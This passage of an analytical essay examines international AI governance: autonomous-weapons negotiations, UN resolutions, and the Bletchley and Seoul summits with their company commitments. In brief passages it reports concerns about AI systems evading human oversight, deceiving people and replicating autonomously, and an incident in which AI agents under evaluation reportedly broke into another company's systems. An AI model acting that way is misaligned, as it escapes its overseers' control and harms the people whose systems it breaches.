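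The chair of the expert group, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, proposed "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which most states endorsed in 2025. India and Israel had reservations, partly because they did not know whether it would apply during design as well as use. A deeper disagreement was whether the law already requires such control. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thought it does, by implication. The United States thought control and judgment were useful guidance on obeying the law but not legal requirements.

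The December 2025 draft leaves open whether human control is a legal duty. It says human judgement and control "is needed to ensure" that the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems complies with international law, and that states "should" provide it through a list of measures. The wording is an example of constructive ambiguity, since Austria can read "is needed" as a legal duty and the United States can read it as practical advice.

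The draft also follows what negotiators call the two-tier approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. It would ban weapons that nobody could use lawfully, such as those whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. States also could not manufacture these weapons, except in small numbers for training and for developing countermeasures. For all other LAWS, the draft would restrict the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks. It would also require testing, training and measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

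Most of the new demands are in the regulated tier, because the banned tier covers weapons that are already illegal to use. A government that believes existing law is sufficient can easily accept the draft's narrow bans and will object mainly to the regulations. Campaigners want the banned tier to include any autonomous weapon that targets people.

The scope of both tiers depends on the definition, so governments argued over single words. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping "lethal", while most others thought the word described a weapon's effect and could create a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, to exclude guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and Britain thought "select" already included identification and that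 adding "identify" might exclude too much. Bruun and colleagues conclude that these seemingly technical disputes reflect states' vested interests in how broad the rules should be.

Even so, the group provisionally agreed on a definition. The December 2025 draft keeps both "lethal" and "identify", and adds that a weapon can count as a LAWS without killing anyone. According to a note at the top, no part of the draft had consensus until the whole text did.

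### The cuts of September 2026

The group had until the end of 2026 to produce what its mandate called "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". By September 2025, 42 states had declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

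During the final session, the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions. According to a senior diplomat cited in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026), the US position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States wanted something closer to guidelines than a binding treaty, and Russia, India and Turkey supported this. The United States formally asked at least six other countries to back its position.

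The Washington Post later reported that one deletion was a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's summary, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). A Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), lists two more deleted requirements, that the systems operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that users consider ethics. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and small delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

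These deletions affected both framings. A rule that a weapon must be predictable protects against a system that behaves unexpectedly, while a rule that a person must review its targets limits what an army can delegate. Both rules would have restricted how the United States and Russia could use weapons they are developing.

The Pentagon's 2023 directive contained provisions similar to some of the deleted ones, as 凤凰网 notes. But President Trump had ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026, and the government had not published the new version by late September. American diplomats may therefore have been removing language that their own military was about to abandon, rather than rejecting at the UN rules that Washington accepted at home.

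On 5 September the 128 countries agreed on a text defining LAWS, Arab News reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the text did not reflect all the progress the group had made, but considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. The CCW's review conference in November was to decide whether to begin negotiations.

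### "Negotiate" and "elaborate"

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort to negotiate a binding protocol. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia blocked the agenda on the first day.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, so its judgements are partisan, but it records how the wording changed.

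| When | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
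| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

A promise to "negotiate" usually implies a treaty, but governments can "elaborate" almost anything, including a list of good practices. Russia's head of delegation reportedly told others that Moscow had not authorized the delegation to negotiate anything.

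The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument, and left open whether the instrument will be binding. The Swiss presidency defended the compromise as a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

These words reflected a dispute about whether autonomous weapons need new law. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs them, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. The case against new law has some force. Existing law requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and take precautions, whichever weapon the attacker uses. A new rule might also forbid a weapon that would harm fewer civilians than a frightened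 soldier would.

Most governments at the conference replied that these laws were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Someone has to judge whether expected civilian harm is excessive, but the law does not specify how long before an attack they may make that judgment, or how much they must know about what the weapon will find. Each state can answer those questions in its own interest. The disagreement is therefore over who should decide what the law means for these weapons, and states with advanced weapons have the most to lose from a common answer.

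### The votes in New York

Supporters of new rules also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. Austria led the sponsors of three resolutions on LAWS. The first passed by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023, the second by 166 to 3 in 2024 and the third by 164 to 6 in 2025. Russia voted against all three, arguing that the CCW was the right forum and that a parallel discussion in New York would undermine it. Keeping the subject in the CCW would also preserve Russia's veto. The United States supported the first two resolutions and opposed the third.

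The Assembly took up other military uses of AI in resolution 79/239 of December 2024, which passed by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. According to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, the resolution affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system and requested a report from the Secretary-General. The resolution dealt with "opportunities and challenges" and did not choose between describing AI as a tool and describing it as an agent.

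Its successor in 2025 called for three days of informal talks. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved it by 166 votes to 5. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Explaining its vote, the US delegation objected to the prospect of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

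The United States had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier, before President Trump returned to office. The two resolutions described AI in much the same way, and neither restricted any weapon, so the description cannot explain why the vote changed. But the government had changed, and the new one saw AI as a race and was suspicious of any international process that might slow it down. Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reported that the United States stayed away from the talks in Geneva in June 2026.

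### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

In 2023 and 2024 the United States preferred voluntary commitments to treaties, though it wanted other governments to make them too. In February 2023 it launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and it published the final version that November. More than 50 states endorsed it, but China and Russia did not. The final version dropped a commitment on human control of nuclear weapons that had been in an early version.

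States that endorse the declaration say they will review AI weapons for legality, test them, train the people who use them and have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. Although the text mostly treats AI as equipment, they also say they will be able to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The main standard is that staff exercise "appropriate care", rather than human judgment and control. Each government decides whether it has met that standard, so the United States could lead the effort with little constraint on its own plans.

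The Netherlands and South Korea organised a parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States and China both endorsed the call to action from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a Blueprint for Action, which included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* notes that China did not sign.

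At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the Pathways to Action, which was supposed to put the ideas of the first two summits into practice. Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did.

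The fall from more than 60 signatures to 35 fits the idea that governments become more cautious as promises become more practical. But it also followed the change of government in Washington, and some allies may have hesitated to sign something the United States had rejected. Three summits are too few to separate the two explanations.

### Five questions, and what blocked agreement

| Text | Source of harm | What it restricts | Who owes the duty | Who refused | How a breach would show |
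|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles, 2019 | People who use weapons unlawfully | Nothing beyond existing law | States and individuals, never machines | Nobody | No means of checking |
| China's proposed ban, 2018 | A weapon that nobody can stop | Use of weapons with all five features | States | The group never adopted it | Someone would have to field such a weapon |
| Draft on LAWS, December 2025 | Unlawful use, and weapons whose effects users cannot foresee | Use, delegation and some manufacture | States | The United States and Russia sought cuts in 2026 | States investigate their own incidents |
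| Review conference mandate, 2026 | Left open | Nothing yet | States, which must keep talking | Russia refused "negotiate"; the United States opposed a treaty mandate | The group would miss its 2028 deadline |
| Resolution 79/239, 2024 | "Challenges", unspecified | Nothing | States, as a recommendation | Russia and North Korea | No means of checking |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Careless use and unintended behaviour | Development and use, voluntarily | States that endorse it | China and Russia | States judge themselves |

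Verification does not seem to have blocked the CCW talks directly, because the negotiators never got far enough to argue about inspections. The December 2025 draft does not provide for any, and its exchange of information about legal reviews is voluntary. Checking compliance with a duty of human control would be difficult, because the same drone can attack with or without human permission, depending on its software.

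Disagreement over the definition was an obstacle for years, and it let governments support rules in principle while excluding their own weapons. But it cannot explain the failure in November 2026, because all 128 countries had agreed on a definition two months earlier. That night, Russia refused the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", which concern what states must do rather than what a machine is.

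The two framings also served similar interests. Russia treats autonomous weapons as ordinary equipment covered by existing law, which leaves armies free to develop them. China's 2018 definition describes them as uncontrollable agents, but hardly any weapon meets it, so armies remain almost as free. If opposite descriptions protect the same freedom, a government can choose whichever is more convenient.

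*Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) puts innovation, military advantage and great-power status first among the motives, and the record of 2026 mostly supports that. The concern was not limited to great powers. Near the end of one United Nations meeting, according to the transcript, Türkiye's delegate asked for the record to show that nothing in the final report limits legitimate research, development and industrial activity, or requires anyone to share source code or training data.

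Military interest would not have stopped the majority without the consensus rule, however, since governments with the same interests lost all the General Assembly votes. The forum also affects what Washington will accept. Trump and Xi reached their understanding in Shenzhen on human involvement in military decisions in the same month that the United States opposed a treaty mandate in Geneva.

The wording may still have helped among governments that wanted an agreement. "Context-appropriate human control and judgment" allowed states with different views of the law to support the same draft, and the number ready to negotiate on that draft rose from 42 to over 70 in a year. These governments could now take it to the General Assembly or outside the UN, as other governments did with the treaties on antipersonnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China never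 joined either treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way would probably start without them.

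## Bletchley and Seoul, 2023 and 2024: misuse and loss of control in one text

In the autonomous weapons talks, campaigners wanted rules for equipment that armies were already developing. Britain asked for much less when it invited governments, companies and researchers to Bletchley Park in November 2023 to discuss frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, endorsed a declaration. Six months later, at a second summit in Seoul, ministers wrote far more openly about AI systems evading human oversight. The EU and 27 countries signed that statement, but China did not.

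### One sentence, two dangers

Both framings appear in one sentence of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The attending governments agreed that substantial risks may arise from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They also warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

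Because the text joined misuse and "issues of control" with "or", nobody had to rank the two dangers. A government that thought of AI as an instrument could agree about misuse and accept the rest of the sentence as a courtesy to the host, while one that feared runaway systems could do the reverse. "Issues of control" is also vaguer than "loss of control", which is itself loosely defined.

Because the sentence sorts dangers by intention, it has no clear place for delegation, or for people who release an autonomous system on purpose.

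The governments partly explained both dangers by saying that the capabilities of these models "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". If the cause is ignorance, the remedy is research, and a government can pay for research without accusing a rival or stopping a laboratory. In Entman's scheme, a frame links a problem to a cause and a cure, and the link from ignorance to research made the governments' sentence so easy to accept. The examples lean towards the tool framing, since cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation mostly bring human attackers and liars to mind. The governments offered no example that could only be a control problem.

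### Promises that serve both dangers

The governments agreed to build a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks and to develop their own national policies, including better tools for testing models. They also promised to support an international research network on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. They said that companies developing frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring its safety, including by testing it, and encouraged them to be open about how they would prevent "misuse and issues of control".

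All of this works whether AI is described as a tool or as an agent. Testers worried about misuse might remove a model's safeguards and ask it for help with a pathogen. Testers worried about loss of control might give it a task and watch whether it tries to evade its supervisors. Both kinds of test need skilled staff, agreed measurements and access to the model before release, so a government could pay for them without deciding which danger was real.

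The declaration sets no limits on AI development, such as a cap on computing power, a licensing requirement or a pause. The governments qualified their promises with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, and twice allowed for differences in "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Companies had the strongest responsibility under the declaration but were not parties to it. It would be difficult for a government to break the declaration except by refusing to attend the next meeting.

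The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists several stronger ideas. They included the ideas that governments might presume a model dangerous until someone had proved it safe, that they should test models early in training, before there was a finished product to release, and that any AI running critical infrastructure should have "an infallible off-switch". All three would have restricted development or deployment, and the participants agreed to return to them at later summits.

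On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group that did not include China made the more practical promise. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries and the EU, together with leading AI companies, backed testing the next generation of models before and after release. The governments planned to share results with other countries where they could do so safely, and spoke of working with governments that had "aligned interests". They wrote about national security, safety and harm to society, but did not mention misuse or control.

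### What each government took home

Press accounts of the summit focused on who was in which room and included little about how diplomats drafted the risk sentence, so the finished text and the delegates' speeches are the best guide to what each party gained. Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer*, attributed the lack of firm commitments to the declaration being the first of its kind and a compromise between "frenemies and outright rivals".

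Britain got the summit itself. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, called the declaration a "landmark achievement" in the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), and South Korea and France agreed to host the next summits. The United States accepted no limits and used the occasion to announce its own safety institute, a week after Sunak had promised the world's first. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) treated this as a sign that Washington would not cede leadership to an ally. Meyer thought neither country had lost, since the two institutes were going to work together. The EU, which was finishing an AI Act that sorts systems by risk, got a line in the declaration allowing "classifications and categorisations of risk".

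Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, had criticised the invitation to China, and the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, said it might not be right for China to join sessions meant for like-minded countries. In his opening speech, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, defended the open release of AI models and said that every nation has the right to develop and use AI (Henshall and Gordon, 2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*). One analyst took the remark about rights as a reference to US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which Washington had tightened two weeks earlier.

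The declaration does not mention chips or open models, so China did not have to endorse the restrictions to sign it, and the United States did not have to defend them. China also remained free to regulate as it liked. The four references to "existing international fora" probably suited China, which has more influence at the UN than at a British summit. Wu told the meeting that Beijing was ready to help build an international "governance framework", according to the South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023). Chinese state media was more critical. Analysts in the Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* accused Western countries of courting China on some subjects while trying to hold it back on others.

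Developing countries got commitments to capacity building and to closing the "development gap", and a separate paragraph on bias, privacy and other existing harms from AI. In the discussions, participants pointed out that poorer countries might lack the means to build AI but would still feel its effects. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced an £80 million programme for responsible AI in Africa. India also benefited from the development commitments, and the line about "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation would suit any government that hoped to build an AI industry. Participants also welcomed India's upcoming term as chair of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group.

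Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI risks at Cambridge, was encouraged by the range of signatories. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), he concluded that there was more room for agreement than people often think, though the real test would be cooperation on concrete steps. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was much less hopeful. He told Henshall and Gordon that the United States had declared "something close to economic war" on China. He also suggested that Beijing might become keener on strict safety rules if it decided it could not keep up, because the rules would slow the Americans down. On this sceptical view of framing, states start from their interests and then adopt the language of safety to suit them.

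Both views fit a text that required very little of its signatories, as Australia's example shows. An Australian commenter on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that a prominent participant in a government consultation in August 2023 had likened AI to a kitchen knife, useful for good and for harm. The commenter also wrote that a senior adviser had compared regulating advanced AI to the Wright brothers planning rules for a Mars colony. Less than three months later, Australia endorsed a declaration that warned of "unintended issues of control". The commenter credited local AI safety advocates, who may have changed some minds, but the government could sign without changing any policy.

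### The words the governments left out

The same forum post noted that the declaration "stops short of mentioning or directly alluding to AI takeover" or to everyone dying. But Sunak had said that the risks could extend as far as human extinction, and some of the Chinese academics at Bletchley had signed a statement about AI's "existential risk to humanity" that called for stricter measures than the declaration contained.

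The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between the declaration, which 28 governments had to endorse word for word, and the chair's summary of the same meeting, which the British government wrote. In the summary, participants found misuse, "loss of control" and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing", and Britain counted loss of control among "the most extreme risks of all". The declaration refers instead to "issues of control".

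So stronger wording may well have been harder to agree on, even with the same promises attached. One possible reason is that words like "takeover" would have strengthened the case for measures that participants had put off, such as proof of safety before release. Another is that many governments did not believe in takeover. The two documents are not enough to tell which reason is right. Seoul is a better test because ministers there did agree on more explicit language.

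### What ministers wrote in Seoul

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced three main texts in two days. On the first day, leaders met by video and adopted the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The participants were the same ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing plan at Bletchley. They supported safety institutes and more research cooperation, and added democratic values, innovation and inclusivity. Although the participants were close allies, they referred only to a "broad range of risks" and did not mention misuse or loss of control.

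The ministers who met the next day were a much more varied group, and their statement was blunter. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) has one paragraph on misuse and another on loss of control.

The misuse paragraph covers models that could help "non-state actors" develop, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. It does not mention states that might do the same, which fits the expectation that governments find it easier to condemn outsiders than each other. Ministers could also cite the existing conventions against chemical and biological weapons and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep such weapons from non-state actors.

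The other paragraph recognises that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". The ministers listed ways this could happen, including getting round safeguards, manipulation and deception. They also listed "autonomous replication and adaptation" without explicit human permission, meaning that a system copies itself and changes to suit new conditions.

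"Propensity" is the most telling word, because a tool such as a kitchen knife has capabilities, but only something that acts can have propensities. The ministers had no treaty to cite here, so they called for more empirical data and for work with companies on safeguards, such as the capacity for "meaningful human oversight". Later in the same statement they described AI as "a tool for enriching individual creative endeavors", apparently without seeing a conflict.

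Ministers made one plan that might eventually have restricted development, which was to try to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe unless someone reduces them, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds, and the commitment covered both weapons and evasion of oversight. But France chose a different subject for its February 2025 summit. *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, had already reported officials as saying that safety would be one of five topics there.

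### Did blunter language cost signatures?

| Text | Misuse | Control | Who agreed | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Intentional misuse" | "Unintended issues of control" | 28 countries and the EU, including China | Joint research and separate national policies |
| Bletchley testing statement, November 2023 | Not named | Not named | 10 countries, the EU and leading companies | Test models before and after release |
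| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Not named | Not named | The same 10 countries and the EU | Support safety institutes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons | Evading oversight, deceiving people, replicating | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Try to propose risk thresholds |
| Company commitments, May 2024 | "Foreseeable use and misuse" | Not named | 16 companies | Stop if risks exceed the company's own thresholds |

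Describing AI as an agent does not seem to have put many governments off. The Seoul ministerial statement lost three of the 28 countries that had signed at Bletchley (Brazil, China and Ireland) and gained Mexico and New Zealand. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates accepted its paragraph on autonomous replication. Ireland belongs to the EU, which signed. Brazil's absence is harder to explain, but one country out of 28 is weak evidence that the description deterred governments.

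The guest list explains the leaders' declaration well. CSIS reported that the organisers used the same invitations as at Bletchley but invited China only to the ministerial meeting, so the leaders' text was never open to China in the way the ministers' was.

Attendance does not explain which governments signed the Seoul ministerial statement. According to the UK government, Chinese officials attended in person and joined the discussions on safety. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea’s Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* reported that Chinese representatives signed the statement, but neither the statement nor the official list of signatories includes China. Governments could apparently also sign without attending, since the South Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily counted 21 delegations at the session, fewer than the 28 signatories.

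The wording may have influenced China's decision to accept the milder text and stay out of the blunter one, but it was probably not the main reason, since the two texts also differ in what they ask for. The ministers in Seoul wanted outside evaluation of powerful models, shared test data and joint work through a group of safety institutes that Washington, London and their allies were building without China. Beijing's own Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, had already called for AI to remain under human control. The Chinese developer Zhipu also signed the company commitments in Seoul, which were stricter than anything the ministers asked of governments. Without an explanation from Beijing, this remains an inference from one government's response to two texts.

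The rest of the comparison suggests that the size of the group depended on what its members had to do together. Ten friendly countries and the EU could agree to share test results, while nearly 30 countries could agree to describe a runaway AI system as long as the agreement required little more than that.

### The institutes and the scientific report

Sunak announced the British AI Safety Institute the week before the summit, but the two risks in the declaration gave it and the later institutes a broad remit. The British one was to study everything from bias and misinformation to loss of control. By the end of the Seoul summit, Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced institutes too, with C$50 million set aside for the Canadian one, and the EU's AI Office was to do the same job. Ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to link the institutes in a network, and the Korea Economic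 Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported plans for a meeting in San Francisco later that year.

The institutes matter for later agreements because they can do what inspectors would need to do. Fearon expects governments that cannot monitor a promise to start by discussing how they might monitor it. The network is a reasonable example, except that it did not include China, the state the Americans would most want to monitor. Two of the institutes have since been given names that move away from the agent framing. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, which suggests a concern with attackers, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few months later.

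The scientific report had wider membership. At Bletchley all the countries present, including China, welcomed a British plan for a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and deep learning pioneer. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit, and the series became the International AI Safety Report. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the panel advising the latest edition has nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its contributors include Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists, who co-wrote a call for tighter regulation of advanced AI just before Bletchley. Scientists from rival countries could therefore keep working on a common account of loss of control after their governments stopped signing the same statements.

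That account is cautious. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant ways, such as working autonomously. They noted that experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was. They treated the risk as a question of what a system can do, what it tends to do and where people deploy it, which is much more precise than "issues of control". Researchers have taken up the subject as ordinary technical work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a section on assessing the risk, alongside sections on system evaluations and secure testing facilities. Events have moved faster than the reports. In the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that the conditions for losing control had come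 together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory", after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

### What the companies promised

Companies made the only promise from either summit to hold back development. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents, lists 16 signatories. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States; Mistral from France; Samsung and Naver from South Korea; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates; and Zhipu from China.

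Each company promised to take the following steps:

1. Assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, as appropriate, during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them.
3. Explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds.
4. Not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not do so.
5. Publish a safety framework describing all this before the French summit.

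The fourth step is a limit on development, which governments avoided promising. The companies promised it without mentioning loss of control, deception or replication. They wrote about "foreseeable use and misuse" and severe risks in general, and a company could set a threshold for either misuse or loss of control. The strictest promise at the two summits therefore used almost no language describing AI as an agent. The frankest language of that kind accompanied a promise to gather data.

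The companies could accept the limit because each would apply it to itself. A company chooses its thresholds, with advice from governments and others "as appropriate", and decides whether its own model has crossed them. It may withhold commercially sensitive details from the public, though it should share them with trusted bodies such as its home government.

An earlier promise had already shown how weak voluntary testing could be. At Bletchley, four major developers agreed to let the British institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three had not provided access by late April 2024. Asked by Computer Weekly when it would push for mandatory commitments, the British technology department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

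The companies did better on publication, which anyone can check. More organisations had joined the commitments by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework during 2025. It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether any company has stopped work because it reached its own threshold.

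A company that did reach its threshold would be in the same position as a state that restrains itself while its rival races, but it would have an easier way out than a state bound by a treaty. The signatories reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve", provided that they publish the change and give their reasons, so a company under pressure from competitors could raise its threshold this way without breaking its promise.

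## The UN resolutions and the European treaty of 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024, two months before ministers in Seoul wrote about AI systems that evade human oversight. The United States led that resolution and China led a second one in July, and all 193 member states let both pass without a vote. In September the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. In all three texts, harm comes mainly from people who build or use AI badly, and loss of control hardly appears.

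### Human control in China's initiative

China had already asked for human control, among many other things, in its Global AI Governance Initiative. Xi Jinping announced the initiative on 18 October 2023, according to China's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). He was addressing countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme, a day after Washington tightened its limits on chip sales. Zhang (2023), China's ambassador to the UN, then asked in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* for the text to become a General Assembly document.

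The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for human control in part of one sentence. It says organisations that research and develop AI should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". China gave no example of a system escaping control and no test for deciding whether one had.

China gave much more space to misuse and access. It opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs, and called for joint action against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. It said all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system. It also opposed "exclusive groups" that hold other countries back and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, which seems to be a complaint about the American chip restrictions.

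The demand for human control would limit what a laboratory does with its own systems, while the demand for equal access would limit what Washington can refuse to sell. A developing country that wanted better chips could support the Initiative because it called for equal access, and treat human control as an engineering standard. China also risked little by asking for human control, because it would decide for itself whether Chinese laboratories had achieved it.

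### The American resolution

In the UN General Assembly resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), governments presented AI mainly as a means to development. They expected it to speed up progress towards the 17 Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 2030 targets on poverty, health and other issues. They resolved to close digital gaps between and within countries, and called for money, training and technology for developing countries. Technology would be transferred only "on mutually agreed terms", so no company or government would have to share it.

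The governments attributed the risks to the "improper or malicious design, development, deployment and use" of AI systems. "Malicious" covers misuse, and "improper" also covers carelessness, such as building a system without adequate safeguards. The harms they feared include discrimination, wider inequality, damage to privacy and unreliable information. "Accidents", near the end of the list, is the closest the clause gets to loss of control, but even these accidents result from something a person did improperly. At Bletchley, governments had allowed for control problems that nobody intended, without saying whose conduct was to blame.

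The resolution has a clause on human oversight, but it concerns people affected by a machine's decision. Under it, governments should promote oversight through measures such as human review of automated decisions, a human alternative, or redress. For example, someone whose loan application a machine had rejected could ask a person to review it. These measures are a sensible response to delegating decisions to machines, but they would not help an engineer whose system was working around its operators. The clauses on testing AI before deployment and on reporting "incidents" could help with either problem.

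The firmest sentence calls on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. It covers conduct that is already illegal, as does the banned tier in the autonomous weapons draft.

The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, used more dramatic language when she introduced the text. She said governments had to "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use* also quotes her on "existential, universal challenges". In arguments about AI, "existential" usually refers to human extinction, but her example was the damage to political debate from deepfakes, which people make to deceive others.

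The United States had consulted more than 120 countries on the draft. It introduced the text on 11 March with 55 sponsors, and by the time of adoption ten days later more than 120 other members had co-sponsored or backed it, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. China, which was not among the original sponsors, joined them. The text was adopted without a vote because no government asked for one. Some governments may have disliked it but decided that a public objection was not worth the trouble, and there is no roll call to identify them.

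### The Chinese resolution

China's resolution followed on 1 July after four rounds of consultations, according to Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024). The United States co-sponsored it, and China had co-sponsored the earlier US resolution.

To reach agreement, China had toned down the complaints in its Initiative. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) omits the references to "exclusive groups" and "coercive measures". In the resolution, governments noted with concern that actions "inconsistent with international law" could hinder AI development, and called for a "non-discriminatory business environment". China can cite both phrases against American export controls. The United States can accept them because it regards those controls as lawful, and the phrases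 do not mention chips or any country. This looks like constructive ambiguity, although neither government has explained the wording in those terms.

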